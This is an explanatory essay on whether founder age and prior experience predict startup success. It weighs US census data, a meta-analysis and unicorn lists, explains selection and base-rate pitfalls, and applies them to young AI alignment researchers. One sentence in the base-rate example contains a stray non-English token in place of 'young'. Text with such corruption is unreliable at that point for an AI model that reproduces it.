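# Founder Age and Prior Experience: What the Evidence Says About Startups and Research Organizations

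## What is being measured when founders are compared by age

Economists and management scholars have tried for years to establish whether older or more experienced people start better companies. A founder is someone who starts an organization and works in it at the beginning, though studies differ in how they identify founders. Nearly all the studies concern businesses, but their results also bear on whether a funder or mentor should encourage a 25-year-old alignment researcher to found an organization now or to work under others first.

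Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. One of its problems is how to oversee systems that produce more work, or more difficult work, than people can review. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 400 full-time equivalents for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. Very few people can have ten years' experience in the field, and 80,000 Hours notes that it has many early-career people and few seasoned managers. As a result, people in their twenties often do work that a 45-year-old would do in another field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with senior mentors, began as a part-time project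 of Stanford students. Its median fellow is 27 and about 15 percent already hold a PhD, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Around one in ten alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup, by MATS's own count.

MATS now supports both founding and research. The track described in *Founding and Field Building*, which started with the autumn 2026 cohort, gives fellows 12 weeks, with a possible extension, to launch something new with weekly guidance from people who have done it before. The MATS Residency supports a researcher for 6 to 24 months on a single ambitious agenda. People in the field disagree about which route to recommend. Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) for raising the status of founders, while one reply to the post advised founding a research organization only after gaining some experience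 in the field.

### The common arguments for youth and for experience

Some prominent founders believe that young people make better founders. Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook as a student, once said that "young people are just smarter", a remark that Kellogg Insight's *How Old Are Successful Tech Entrepreneurs?* (2018) quotes as typical of the technology industry. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, set an age limit for the Thiel Fellowship, a grant. According to the fellowship's *FAQ*, only people aged 22 or younger without a university degree may apply, and students must drop out to accept a place. Each member of the 2026 class receives $250,000 over two years, according to Chowdhry's *Thiel Foundation* (2026).

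Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in *A Student's Guide to Startups* (2006) that the best age to start a startup is about the mid-twenties, and that he would bet on a 25-year-old over a 32-year-old. The essay lists five advantages of young founders: stamina, poverty, rootlessness, colleagues and ignorance. Stamina matters because startups demand long hours. Poverty helps because founders who live cheaply spend the company's money slowly, which gives them more time to find out what works, and most startups end up doing something other than what they planned. People without a mortgage or a partner can move to wherever the industry is. Students live among potential co-founders, who by 30 have often taken jobs they do not want to leave. Ignorance keeps people from being frightened off, and it sometimes leads them to reinvent a thing without copying outdated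 assumptions. Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, describes a view similar to this last point in Kellogg Insight, that young people are less tied to the current way of doing things.

Much of this is about circumstances that tend to go with youth, rather than youth itself. Graham and Robert Morris were 30 and 29 when they started Viaweb, but they had almost no assets and still lived like 23-year-olds. A 38-year-old researcher with no dependants and modest habits has most of the same advantages. Graham also conceded that the 32-year-old is probably the better programmer, and that the weaker young founders at Y Combinator tended to build what looked like class projects. In his view, such projects lack both intensity and a real problem that the founders keep redefining as they build. By 2006 Y Combinator was advising undergraduates to wait until they had graduated.

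The case for experience starts with what people gain from working. Jones points out that older founders have had decades to learn how to run things and solve problems, and that they may understand a particular market or technology in a way an outsider cannot. They are also more likely to know customers and suppliers, to have managed staff, and to have savings.

Money can favor either younger founders, who may have lower expenses, or older founders, who may have more savings. Both affect how long a founder can keep going without income. A 25-year-old with $10,000 who spends $2,000 a month can last five months, while a 45-year-old with $120,000 who spends $8,000 a month can last fifteen. With different figures, the order could reverse. Reasoning like this can identify possible mechanisms, but comparing their sizes requires data, and people easily confuse the different kinds of data available.

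### Three quantities

The most commonly cited figure is the average age of successful founders when they started their companies. Graham had used one in an earlier talk, saying that the founders of Yahoo, Google and Microsoft averaged 24, and asking why undergraduates should not start companies too. The best-known competing figure is 45.0. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of government records, reports this as the mean age at founding for the fastest-growing one in a thousand new American firms. A 25-year-old cannot judge the odds of success from either average alone, because each depends on how many people of every age try to start companies.

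Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people aged 25 and 4,000 people aged 45 each start a company, and that 1 percent of each group succeeds. The younger group has 10 successes and the older group has 40. The average age of the successful founders is (10 × 25 + 40 × 45) ÷ 50, or 41, even though age has no effect on the chance of success.

If the 25-year-olds instead succeed twice as often, at 2 percent, and the older group's rate stays the same, there are 20 young successes and 40 older ones, and the average successful founder is about 38. Someone who saw only that average would probably conclude that experience helps, even though the年轻 founders are twice as likely to succeed. The average is informative only when compared with the average age of all founders, which is 41 in both versions of the example. When successful founders are younger on average than all founders, as in the second version,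 success is associated with youth. Graham's average of 24 can't be compared in this way because it leaves out founders of the same age whose companies failed.

The success rate by age removes this problem. It is the share of founders of a given age who reach a stated level of success, and Jones compares it to a batting average in baseball. Kellogg Insight separates this rate from the number of attempts. A 40-year-old is 2.1 times as likely as a 25-year-old to found a highly successful startup, defined as one in the top 0.1 percent. People aged 40 make up 3.0 percent of founders and people aged 25 make up 1.7 percent, so the older group makes nearly 1.8 times as many attempts. Each attempt by a 40-year-old is 1.3 times as likely to succeed, so the gap comes more from the number of attempts than from the success rate. (The published figures are rounded, so multiplying 1.8 by 1.3 gives slightly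 more than 2.1.)

A funder advising a particular researcher needs to know how waiting would affect that person. This effect is the difference between what would happen if she founded an organization at 25 and what would happen if she first worked for others and founded one at, say, 32. Nobody can observe both outcomes. The success rate of today's 32-year-old founders may differ from her own chances at that age, because they are different people with different histories.

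Success rates by age also count only people who founded an organization, so they leave out those who planned to do it later and never did. Graham worried in 2006 that a pleasant employer could keep a would-be founder indefinitely, and Google seemed to be producing no startups for that reason. Suppose a person's chance of success is 1 percent at 25 and would be 1.3 percent at 40, but there is only a 60 percent chance of still making the attempt by then. Seen from age 25, waiting has a 0.78 percent chance of leading to a successful company, which is worse than starting at once. However, the years spent working for someone else may be valuable in themselves, both for the research they produce and for what they teach. A founder who fails at 25 can also try again at 40.

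### Selection effects

Even a well-measured success rate can mislead about the effect of waiting to found an organization, because of selection effects. These are differences in outcomes caused by who ends up in a group rather than by what its members have done or learned.

In another invented case, 1,000 people want to found a company. Of these, 100 are unusually able and have a 5 percent chance of success at any age, while the other 900 have a 1 percent chance at any age. If all of them start companies at 25, the expected number of successes is 14 (5 plus 9), a rate of 1.4 percent. In a second group of 1,000 people with the same abilities but aged 45, all 100 of the most able start companies, but only 300 of the other 900 do, because most have comfortable jobs and stay in them. The expected number of successes is then 8 (5 plus 3) among 400 founders, a rate of 2 percent. The rate is more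 than two fifths higher at 45 only because fewer of the less able people start companies, so a 25-year-old would not improve their chances by waiting.

The bias can also work against older founders. If the most able people start companies young, get rich and stop, older founders as a group will look worse than they would have if everyone had waited.

Programmes for young founders select hard, so their records are difficult to use as evidence about age. The Thiel Fellowship requires applicants to show meaningful progress toward a concrete vision before it funds them, and people who can do that at 20 might well have succeeded after finishing a degree. Y Combinator went further, with a stated policy of funding only those undergraduates it could not talk out of starting. Graham's example of a promising student founder was Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, whom he called "a very unusual guy".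 Encouraging people to found organizations means persuading a larger and less determined group to start, and good results from such selective programmes are weak evidence of how that group would do.

Evidence in favour of experience calls for similar caution. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows who arrive at MATS with prior research experience do much better on average than those with less. They may have learned to do research in those earlier posts, but laboratories and professors choose whom to take on, and presumably chose many of these people because they were already good. Either or both explanations could be true, and the observation is a reason to advise others to get the same experience only if the fellows learned from it.

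### What counts as success

Every success rate also depends on which outcome the researcher measures and what threshold counts as success. Studies of companies mostly use growth, survival, sale of the firm or valuation, and these measures can rank the same founders differently.

Growth can be measured as a percentage or as the number of jobs added. A firm that goes from 4 employees to 12 has tripled by adding 8 jobs, while a firm that goes from 40 to 60 has grown by only half but added 20. Percentages favour founders who start small. Measuring success by survival favours cautious founders, since a consultancy with two staff may last thirty years while a company that gambles on a large market may close in three. A study that counts every acquisition as a success mixes sales that paid the founders well with rescues in which the buyer wanted only the employees.

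Valuation, the price investors put on a firm, poses another problem for comparing founders by age because it partly reflects what investors believe. Venture capitalists invest disproportionately in younger founders, according to Kellogg Insight. Jones suggests that these investors may get a larger stake from founders who have little money of their own, or that they may be wrong about youth. If investors pay more for young founders' firms because they expect the young to do well, the high valuations are not independent proof that the expectation was right.

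The same disagreements appear in published research. Zhao, O'Connor, Wu and Lumpkin combined 102 samples of entrepreneurs in a meta-analysis and found almost no relation between age and overall success (a correlation of 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match). But whether age looked like an advantage depended on the measure. Older entrepreneurs' firms grew more slowly but were larger and had better financial results, and the entrepreneurs were more satisfied with how things had gone. Age was unrelated to whether firms survived. Zhao and colleagues point out that older entrepreneurs tend to have larger businesses, which puts them at a disadvantage when growth is measured as a percentage, as with the 40-person firm.

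The near-zero correlation also hides a difference between age groups. Greater age went with slightly less success in the younger samples and slightly more in the older ones. Because this pattern compares different groups of people, it does not show what happens to a person who waits, but it is a reason not to assume that each extra year helps by the same amount. *Older Entrepreneurs as Successful as Their Younger Counterparts, Study Reveals* (Gallagher, 2020) reports Zhao's advice that people in early mid-life should carefully assess their resources before starting a company. A 25-year-old researcher who waits ten years will be 35, which is about that stage of life and still well short of 45.

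For an alignment research organization, all four commercial measures (growth, survival, sale and valuation) are poor measures of whether its findings make AI systems safer. Three people might develop a method for detecting deception in AI systems, see every large developer adopt it, and close their organization after two years because the job was done. They would have failed on all four measures. The figures the field publishes also have limits. MATS reports that its researchers have written more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations, and have founded organizations including Apollo Research. Citations record the attention of other researchers, and a count of organizations founded includes any that did nothing useful.

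## Founder age and company growth in US administrative data

Early figures on the ages of technology founders came mostly from surveys and online profiles. Wadhwa and colleagues (2008) telephoned 1,800 technology and engineering firms, got answers from 28 percent of them, and reported a mean founding age of 39. Ng and Stuart (2016) matched startup databases to LinkedIn profiles and found that people most commonly started technology ventures about five years after college. Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, J. Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda doubted both samples, because firms that answer a telephone survey may differ from firms that don't, and founders with LinkedIn profiles may be younger than founders of fast-growing firms in general. They instead used federal tax and census records, which cover new companies across the American private economy outside farming.

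### Linking tax records to companies

The study draws its firms from the Longitudinal Business Database, a Census Bureau file that tracks every private non-farm business with paid staff from year to year. A firm enters the study in the year it first hires an employee, which may be later than the year its founders began work. The researchers left out sole proprietorships, since few aim to grow. They also left out firms that looked new but contained an older workplace, because these usually come from mergers or reorganizations.

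The business file gives each firm's industry, location and headcount, but not its owners. The researchers identified owners from a tax form called Schedule K-1. Partnerships and S-corporations, whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves, must file one for each owner. These two legal forms make up 73 percent of new businesses other than sole proprietorships. Each K-1 lists the firm's employer number, which links it to the business file, and the owner's social security number, which links it to the owner's date of birth in social security records and to any W-2 forms, on which employers report each worker's wages. (The Census Bureau replaces social security numbers with random codes before researchers see the data.) The researchers counted owners who also earned wages from the firm as founders and the other owners as investors.

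Suppose two people set up an S-corporation that hires its first employee in 2008. One, born in 1974, draws a salary, and the other only invests money. The researchers count only the first as a founder and record an age of 34. They measure the firm's performance by ranking its 2013 headcount against those of other firms that started in 2008.

C-corporations, which pay tax on their own profits, don't file K-1s. For these firms, the researchers treated the three best-paid workers in the first year as the founders. They tested this rule on S-corporations, whose K-1s identify the owners, and found that 90 percent of owners who worked at the firm were among its three highest earners. But the top three typically also included people who owned no part of the company.

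The main measure of success is the number of employees five years after the first hire. High-growth firms are those in the top 10, 5, 1 or 0.1 percent on this measure. Azoulay and colleagues also looked at sales, at growth over three and seven years, and at successful exits, which they define as being bought by another company or selling shares to the public. They dropped acquisitions that left the firm with fewer staff than it started with, to exclude rescues. The K-1 records begin in 2007 and the business file ran to 2014 at the time of the study, so only firms founded from 2007 to 2009 had five years of results.

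### Average ages

The 2.7 million founders in the records have an average age of 41.9. The averages for narrower groups are all within about five years of that.

| Group | Mean age at founding |
|---|---|
| All new firms | 41.9 |
| High-tech sectors | 43.2 |
| Firms with a patent | 44.6 |
| Venture-backed firms | 41.9 |
| Firms in entrepreneurial hubs | 40.8 |
| Venture-backed firms in entrepreneurial hubs | 39.5 |
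| Top 5 percent for growth | 42.1 |
| Top 1 percent for growth | 43.7 |
| Top 0.1 percent for growth | 45.0 |
| Acquired or publicly listed firms | 46.7 |

The hubs are the 50 postal districts that score highest on an index of startup quality. Only 1,900 founders in these districts have venture-backed firms, and their mean age is still close to 40. The youngest group in the main breakdown by place and type of firm is venture-backed founders in New York, with a mean age of 38.7. Mean age varies more by industry than by location. According to Azoulay and colleagues, founders of wireless telecommunications carriers average 38.5 and those of software publishers 39.8, compared with 47.9 in basic chemical manufacturing. Only 3 of 315 industries have a mean below 40.

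As the previous section explained, an average age like 45.0 depends on how many people of each age try to start companies. It is still informative here because the average for all founders is about three years lower. People below their late thirties make up a smaller share of the founders of top 1 percent firms than of all founders. By the mid-to-late forties, the reverse is clearly true.

The age at which people most often start companies is not necessarily the age at which they do it best. Azoulay and colleagues found that workers are most likely to found a company at 38. *Entrepreneurship, age, and the lifespan* (Lévesque, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the past decade of research on age and entrepreneurship. According to *Age is no barrier to starting a business!* (2026), a summary of that review by the business school NEOMA, people become more likely to move into entrepreneurship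 until about 45, then less likely. People may start companies most often at these ages simply because they have more savings, or fewer attractive jobs to choose from.

### How the success rate changes with age

Azoulay and colleagues estimated the success rate by age using a regression with a separate term for each year of age and founders aged 20 and under as the baseline. The outcome was 1 if the founder's firm succeeded and 0 if it did not, so each term is the difference in success rate between that age and the baseline. Separate terms allow the estimated success rate to jump or stay flat between ages instead of following a straight line, as it would with a single term for age.

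A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to reach the top 0.1 percent of firms by growth, and about twice as likely to achieve a successful exit. Both outcomes are rare at either age. Only one firm in a thousand reaches the top 0.1 percent by definition, so the difference in growth is roughly 1 founder in 1,000 versus 1.8 in 1,000.

The rise between 30 and 50 is uneven. Founders below 25 very rarely achieve top growth, but the success rate improves sharply at 25. From 25 to 35 it is "fairly flat", in the researchers' words, and may fall slightly. It rises after 35 and again at 46, and stays high towards 60.

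Founder age also matters more under stricter definitions of success. Founders under 30 were only slightly less likely than older founders to reach the top 10 or top 5 percent, but the gap was wider at the top 1 percent and widest at the top 0.1 percent. Younger founders' firms also closed somewhat more often.

Azoulay and colleagues described the thresholds and plateaus as only a hint in the data, and a rough calculation supports that caution. About 1,700 founders reached the top 0.1 percent. If 1.7 percent of all founders are 25 years old and they succeeded at the average rate, about 29 of the 1,700 would be that age. Their rate is below average, so the real number is perhaps 22. Chance alone would typically move a count of 22 by four or five, or about a fifth. The general pattern of a low start, a flat stretch and a later rise is more reliable than the exact ages of the jumps, such as 46,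 because it rests on many ages at once.

Some of the rise comes from the kinds of business that older people start. If they tend to choose industries where firms employ many people or often get bought, they will look more successful without being better founders. When Azoulay and colleagues compared founders within the same narrow industry, the rise became somewhat less steep but was still substantial until about age 60.

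### Waiting from 26 to 32

A woman of 26 could start a company now or work for someone else until she is 32. Both ages fall in the flat part of the curve, where founders of 32 reach top growth about as often as founders of 26. This comparison is more useful to her than the average age of 45.0, which is far above both ages, or the ratio of 1.8, which compares people of 30 and 50.

The growth results alone give her no reason to expect better odds from being six years older, but they don't prove that the odds are identical. If there are about 100 top-growth founders aged 25 to 29 and about as many aged 30 to 34, chance would typically move the ratio between the two groups' success rates by about 14 percent, so a real gain or loss of 10 percent could easily go unnoticed.

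The exit data give more support for waiting. Azoulay and colleagues describe the rate of successful exits as rising continuously until about age 60. If the rate doubled between 30 and 50 in a straight line, and the same line held at younger ages, a founder of 32 would be nearly 40 percent more likely to achieve a successful exit than one of 26. The researchers also noticed a flat stretch between 25 and 35, which suggests that the true gain is smaller. Only about 0.15 percent of founders in these data had a successful exit, so even the straight-line gain from 26 to 32 would be roughly three more exits for every 10,000 founders.

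For a 26-year-old, the benefit of waiting could depend on how long she waits. Waiting until 40 would take her past the rise in success rates that begins after 35. A 21-year-old student who waited until 25 would leave the age range with the lowest success rate. Kim, who was at Wharton by then, told Knowledge at Wharton that universities which encourage students to start companies during or just after their studies may be pushing them into "a very premature career move". The low success rate below 25 fits that warning. At 26, the case for waiting has to rest on what she would do in the meantime. Kim's main reason for the advice was work experience in the same industry, which predicted success in the study.

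People who feel sure of their idea also can't decide when to start from the curve alone. Kim added that "some ideas just can't wait" and that 19 was the right age for Zuckerberg to start Facebook. If an opportunity will be gone by the time someone is 32, that is a reason to start at 26. Success rates by age can't capture this reason, because they compare founders who each chose when to start.

### Objections and the researchers' checks

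The rule for C-corporations is probably the weakest part of the method. Companies that raise venture capital usually take this legal form, so the tax data don't identify the owners of the firms that most resemble a typical technology startup. If two 24-year-olds start a company, pay themselves very little and hire three engineers in their forties at market salaries, the rule would count the engineers as the founders instead of the two who started the company. Firms that are about to grow quickly seem especially likely to make expensive early hires. If so, the rule would systematically make the founders of successful firms look older than they are.

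Azoulay and colleagues checked this by analysing the legal forms separately. Among partnerships and S-corporations, where they could identify the owners, the founders of the fastest-growing firms were still older than founders in general. For C-corporations, they used the Annual Survey of Entrepreneurs, a Census Bureau survey of about 290,000 businesses that asks about up to four owners. They again counted only owners who worked at the firm, and found that the faster-growing companies had older founders.

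Success was even more strongly associated with greater age when the top-three rule was applied to every legal form, especially among the very fastest-growing firms. This would be expected if the rule counts some well-paid senior staff as founders. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on the rule, but the main figures use it for C-corporations and so may overstate the advantage of age.

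The survey used as a check began in 2014 and covers only businesses still operating, so a company founded in 2008 had to last six years to appear in it. The sample was also too small to examine groups narrower than the top 1 percent, so the 0.1 percent result for C-corporations has no independent check on who the founders were.

Both definitions also depend on wages. Azoulay and colleagues assumed that owners who run a company pay themselves a salary, as the tax authorities require of corporate officers. Founders who live on savings for the first year might not, and Paul Graham's picture of the young founder living cheaply fits that description well. The study could miss some of these founders or count their better-paid staff as founders instead.

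#### Headcount as a measure of success

In *Old and not-so-rusty*, a largely admiring review of the study, Püttmann (2020) argued that a startup's value would be a better measure than its headcount or sales. His example was WhatsApp, which had only 50 employees in early 2013 and was bought by Facebook a year later for $19 billion. If young founders are more likely to build companies that need few people, a ranking by headcount will undercount their successes.

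Azoulay and colleagues repeated the analysis using sales instead of staff for firms founded in 2007 and 2008, and again found that founders of the top 1 percent were older than founders in general. Measuring success by exits would also capture a company like WhatsApp, and founders whose firms had exits were older still, averaging 46.7. But the study counts a $5 million exit the same as a $19 billion one, and none of its outcomes measures what firms were worth.

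In MIT News' *A business edge that comes with age* (2020), Azoulay said some venture capitalists had objected that the study was about the one-in-a-thousand firm, while they invest in the one-in-a-million firm. He replied that everyone already knew very young people could found enormous companies, and that the question was whether it was likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who generalizes from Facebook, but it doesn't show that the age pattern holds for the one-in-a-million firm. These data could hardly show that, since one in a million of 2.7 million founders is two or three people.

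In the same interview, Azoulay said that there is no such thing as a 25-year-old biotech entrepreneur, because reaching the frontier of knowledge takes a doctorate and several postdoctoral posts. An economy-wide average mixes fields like biotech with others in which a newcomer can catch up in a year or two. The within-industry comparison removes differences in overall success rates between industries, but it still fits one age curve to all industries.

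#### Firms founded around the financial crisis

Püttmann's main criticism concerned the period studied. All the firms with five-year growth figures date from 2007 to 2009, when banks and investors were cutting back. If they first stopped funding risky firms run by young people, young founders would have done unusually badly in those years.

Azoulay and colleagues extended the analysis as far as their data allowed. By measuring growth over three years, they could add firms founded in 2010 and 2011. The mean age of founders in the top 1 percent was 43.8 for firms founded in 2007 and 44.9 for those founded in 2011. In high-tech sectors, where they had founders' ages for firms founded through 2014, the annual average stayed between 43.0 and 43.4. Püttmann considered this insufficient because all these years belong to the crisis or its aftermath.

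He is right that the study does not cover a boom. But if tight credit had been holding back young founders, we would expect the average age of all founders to fall as the economy recovered. Instead, it rose slightly, from 41.8 in 2007 to 42.5 in 2014. This is evidence only about who started companies, and the data on who succeeded end with firms founded in 2011.

He also raised the possibility that the pattern is specific to one generation. People in their forties in 2008 were young during the internet boom of the 1990s, and some may have started their first companies then. Eight years of data are not enough to separate the effect of being 45 from the effect of being born in 1963, because that requires founders from widely separated years.

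#### Different people at each age

None of these checks solves the problem that the 30-year-old and 50-year-old founders are different people. The researchers could compare founders in the same industry, and they looked at prior wages and at the later share prices of a few famous companies, but they did not follow a large group of people to see what happened to those who waited. Azoulay said that knowledge, experience and connections probably contributed to older founders' advantage. He thought people might also learn by founding companies, but said the researchers "can't pin it down". The 1.8 ratio therefore describes American founders in those years well, but it predicts much less reliably how twenty more years would affect any one of them.

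### The meta-analysis of 102 samples

The meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, found almost no overall relation between age and success. It expressed the results of separate studies as correlations and combined them. The samples averaged about 600 entrepreneurs each, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, or some 60,000 people in all. Taken literally, the combined correlation of 0.02 means that differences in age account for 0.04 percent of the variation in success.

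A small correlation between founder age and success is compatible with a success rate that nearly doubles between ages 30 and 50, because correlations are small whenever success is very rare. If 0.10 percent of 500,000 founders aged 30 succeed, and 0.18 percent of 500,000 founders aged 50 do, there are 500 successes in the younger group and 900 in the older. The correlation between being in the older group and succeeding is only about 0.01, because more than 99.8 percent of founders in each group fail to reach the threshold for success.

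The two studies also measure different kinds of success. Most of the measures that Zhao and colleagues combined describe how ordinary businesses are doing, and Azoulay and colleagues also found that age had little effect on ordinary success. The average founder in their top 5 percent was 42.1, 0.2 years older than the average founder overall. Age matters in their data only among the rarest successes, which have little influence on an average over 102 samples.

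The two studies are harder to reconcile on how success varies with age. Zhao and colleagues found a contrast between younger and older samples that suggests a U-shaped curve. Gallagher reports that people who start a business in their twenties do as well as those who start in their fifties, while people who start in their thirties and forties do worse. Zhao, in *Could your 40s be the happiest time of your life?*, puts the lowest point at 42. In the American records, founders below 25 do worst, and the success rate is already rising by the late thirties.

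Part of the conflict may come from different measures of success. Zhao suggests that founders around 40 often have young children and ageing parents, work more than 12 hours a day and have no paid leave. That could lower their satisfaction, and perhaps their profits, even if a few still build very large companies. The relation between age and success was more favourable in samples with more women, who tend to do more of the family care in mid-life, and this supports the family explanation. But Zhao writes that the data did not allow a rigorous test of why entrepreneurs become happier after middle age.

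The method may account for some of the rest. The U comes from comparing samples with different average ages, and those samples may also differ in country, industry and the measure used. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of age varied between parts of the world but did not depend on how long entrepreneurs had been running their firms. They took the second finding as evidence that the survival of the better founders was not driving the result. That finding can't rule out selection before a firm exists, when some people decide to start one and others stay in their jobs.

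The two studies therefore have different implications for a 21-year-old founder, and the American one is the better guide if she wants to build a very fast-growing company. Their results differ much less for ages 26 to 32. Azoulay and colleagues found that the rate of top growth was flat or fell slightly over those years, and Zhao's U-shaped curve also declines gently. Zhao attributes this decline mostly to family duties, so the explanation would apply less to a 32-year-old with no children or parents to look after.

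## Why lists of billion-dollar companies show younger founders

In the census study, founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand firms were 45.0 years old on average when they started them. Lists of unicorns, which are private companies valued at one billion dollars or more, give average founder ages in the early or mid thirties. People who think that technology, or at least AI, favours the young usually cite these lists. Both figures average only successful founders, so neither shows how likely a 25-year-old is to succeed. But a gap of ten years or more is reason to ask how companies get onto the lists.

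### What the lists report

In 2014 Walter Frick of *Harvard Business Review* found that the founders of 35 billion-dollar companies had been 31 on average when they started. Ali Tamaseb, a partner at the venture capital firm DCVC, later built a larger sample for the book *Super Founders*. Fortune's *What does it really take to be a unicorn founder* (2021) describes it as about 200 American startups founded between 2005 and 2018, whose CEOs had a median age of 34 at founding. The oldest founder in the sample started the biotech company Juno Therapeutics at 68, according to BusinessLIVE's *Experience counts as age is no limit for Unicorn founders*, and health and biotech founders were older than the rest. Tamaseb concluded that age does not matter.

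Most recent articles on the subject rely on Antler, a venture capital firm that backs companies at their start. *The Anatomy of Greatness* (Berge, 2026) summarizes Antler's analysis of 1,629 unicorns and 3,512 founders worldwide. By 2024, the average age of unicorn founders had risen to 33, while the average for founders of AI unicorns had fallen to 29 from a peak of 40 in 2020, according to *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

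The year in such a statement could be the year a company started or the year it reached a billion-dollar valuation. A CNBC article reproduced in *AI Unicorn Founders Get Younger, Firms Scale 2 Years Faster* (Low, 2026) gives an average age of 30 "at the time of launch" for 2014, and 34 for founders who reached unicorn status between 2022 and 2024. The ages are therefore ages at founding, and the years are when the companies reached that valuation. The AI figures presumably follow the same rule, although CNBC dates their peak to 2021 instead of 2020.

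AI companies took 4.7 years on average to reach a billion dollars, according to Lichtenberg, compared with about seven for startups in general. At that pace, a company that reached a billion dollars in 2024 began in 2019 or 2020, two or three years before ChatGPT came out. Some of the 2024 group surely rose faster, but many of the young founders behind the figure of 29 probably started without the AI coding tools that people now credit for their success.

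Neither Antler's summary nor the press accounts give the number of AI companies behind each year's average. The whole sample covers 2014 to 2024, according to IANS's *AI driving unicorn creation in India, elsewhere faster than ever*, and 512 of the companies became unicorns in 2021 alone. That leaves about 110 a year across all industries for the other ten years, so the AI group for 2020 may have been very small. If it contained five companies with eleven founders between them, and founders' ages typically differ from the mean by about eight years, chance alone would move the average by 2.4 years, and by more if cofounders tend to be close in age. Measuring the fall from the highest year also exaggerates it, because chance probably raised that year's average. Chance probably can't explain the whole eleven-year drop, but the underlying change could be several years smaller.

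Another venture capital firm, Leonis, found a median founding age of 29 in its list of 100 AI startups, according to the CNBC article. This agrees with Antler's latest figure but does not show whether founders used to be older.

Some lists give founders' ages at a later point than the company's founding. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, tracks every American unicorn since 1995, and Gilson (2021) reports that about 44 percent of their founders were under 40 when their companies became unicorns. The typical founder was therefore slightly over 40. Subtracting the usual seven years between founding and unicorn status gives a founding age in the mid-thirties, close to Tamaseb's 34.

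### How investors shape the lists

Some of the gap between Tamaseb's median founder age of 34 and the census study's mean of 45.0 comes from differences in method. A few founders in their fifties and sixties raise a mean without much affecting a median. Unicorns are also mostly venture-backed technology companies in a few cities, and in the census data, venture-backed founders in entrepreneurial hubs averaged 39.5, whether or not they succeeded. The census study's rule for identifying the founders of C-corporations may also overstate the ages of founders of fast-growing firms.

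Much of the rest may come from investors, who choose which companies can appear on a list. A private company usually gets a public valuation when investors buy some of its shares. A firm that funds its growth from revenue can employ thousands of people without ever getting such a valuation, so a unicorn list would miss it even though the census study would count it as a great success.

In a hypothetical market, 25-year-olds run 1,000 companies and 45-year-olds run 1,000 equally good ones. Investors fund 100 of the first group and 50 of the second, and 2 percent of the funded companies in each group become unicorns. A list of these unicorns has two companies run by 25-year-olds and one run by a 45-year-old, so the average founder age is about 32. If investors had funded both groups equally, the average would have been 35.

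Investors also set the price. If a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion. But the fund's shares often carry extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold, so the other nine tenths are worth less than $900 million. According to Gilson, Strebulaev showed in 2017 that many unicorns were not worth a billion dollars, and that for some the gap between reported and fair value was as much as 196 percent. If investors are more optimistic about young founders, they will value more of those founders' companies at $1 billion or above.

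Generous private valuations can't explain most of the age gap, however. *The Billion-Dollar Founder Study* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covered only American technology companies that had gone public or been acquired for more than a billion dollars in the past 20 years, so stock markets or buyers had confirmed the price. The median age of the main founder was still 35. Most of these companies probably raised venture capital, so investors' choices about whom to fund could have affected this list too.

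### Why venture capitalists might prefer young founders

Jones gave two explanations, cheaper stakes and a mistaken belief in youth. Azoulay and colleagues suggested another, that young people may need outside money more because they have had less time to save. If so, they would make up a large share of the people who ask for it.

Cheaper shares could make it rational for investors to back founders who succeed less often. Suppose an investor with $1 million is choosing between two founders whose companies would each be worth $1 billion if they succeeded. The 25-year-old has a 1 percent chance of success and gives up 20 percent of the company. The 45-year-old has a 1.5 percent chance but, with savings and other offers, gives up only 10 percent. The investor's expected payoff is $2 million from the younger founder and $1.5 million from the older one. If many investors faced this choice, young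 founders would fill the lists of billion-dollar companies even though older founders had better odds.

Researchers would need to know what investors paid and earned by founder age to tell whether backing young founders is a bargain or a mistake, and the census files contain neither figure. The distinction matters less to a would-be founder than to an investor, because in both cases a young person finds it easier to raise money than her chances of success would suggest.

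Some investors say openly that they want young founders. Zhou and Cohen (2025) made the case for them in *From Dorm Rooms to Boardrooms*, written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, but conceded that most founders who raise significant funding are older. O'Donoghue, an analyst at Prof G Media, writes that the firm allocated roughly 18 percent of all American venture capital in a single year. A preference at a firm that large could noticeably change which founders appear on lists of billion-dollar companies.

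### Companies that rise quickly

A list made soon after companies start can include only those that became valuable fast. For example, 100 companies might start in the same year and all eventually be worth a billion dollars. Fifty have founders aged 28 and take four years, while the other fifty have founders aged 42 and take eight. A list made after five years includes only the first fifty, with an average founding age of 28. After ten years, all 100 are on the list and the average is 35. The earlier list makes founders look seven years younger, even though the older founders' companies also reach a billion dollars.

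Antler groups companies by the year they reached a billion dollars, which removes this distortion in an established industry. If both kinds of company have been starting at a steady rate for decades, each year's new unicorns include slow and fast ones in the right proportions. The distortion remains in a new industry. If equal numbers of both kinds start every year from 2020, the new unicorns of 2024 to 2027 will all have founders who started at 28. The average will jump to 35 in 2028, when the first slow companies reach a billion dollars. Generative AI is young enough for something like this to be happening now, so the distortion is more likely to affect Antler's AI average than its average for all unicorns.

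The example assumes that younger founders' companies rise faster, and some European data support this. Antler's *The Era of Execution* (2025) reports that founders of European unicorns were 39 on average when they started their companies. The average was 34 for founders of "rocketships", the companies founded since 2020 that are already unicorns. European startups took an average of 7.2 years to reach a billion dollars, while the rocketships took two. However, there were only 14 rocketships, and founders who started since 2020 could be younger for reasons unrelated to speed.

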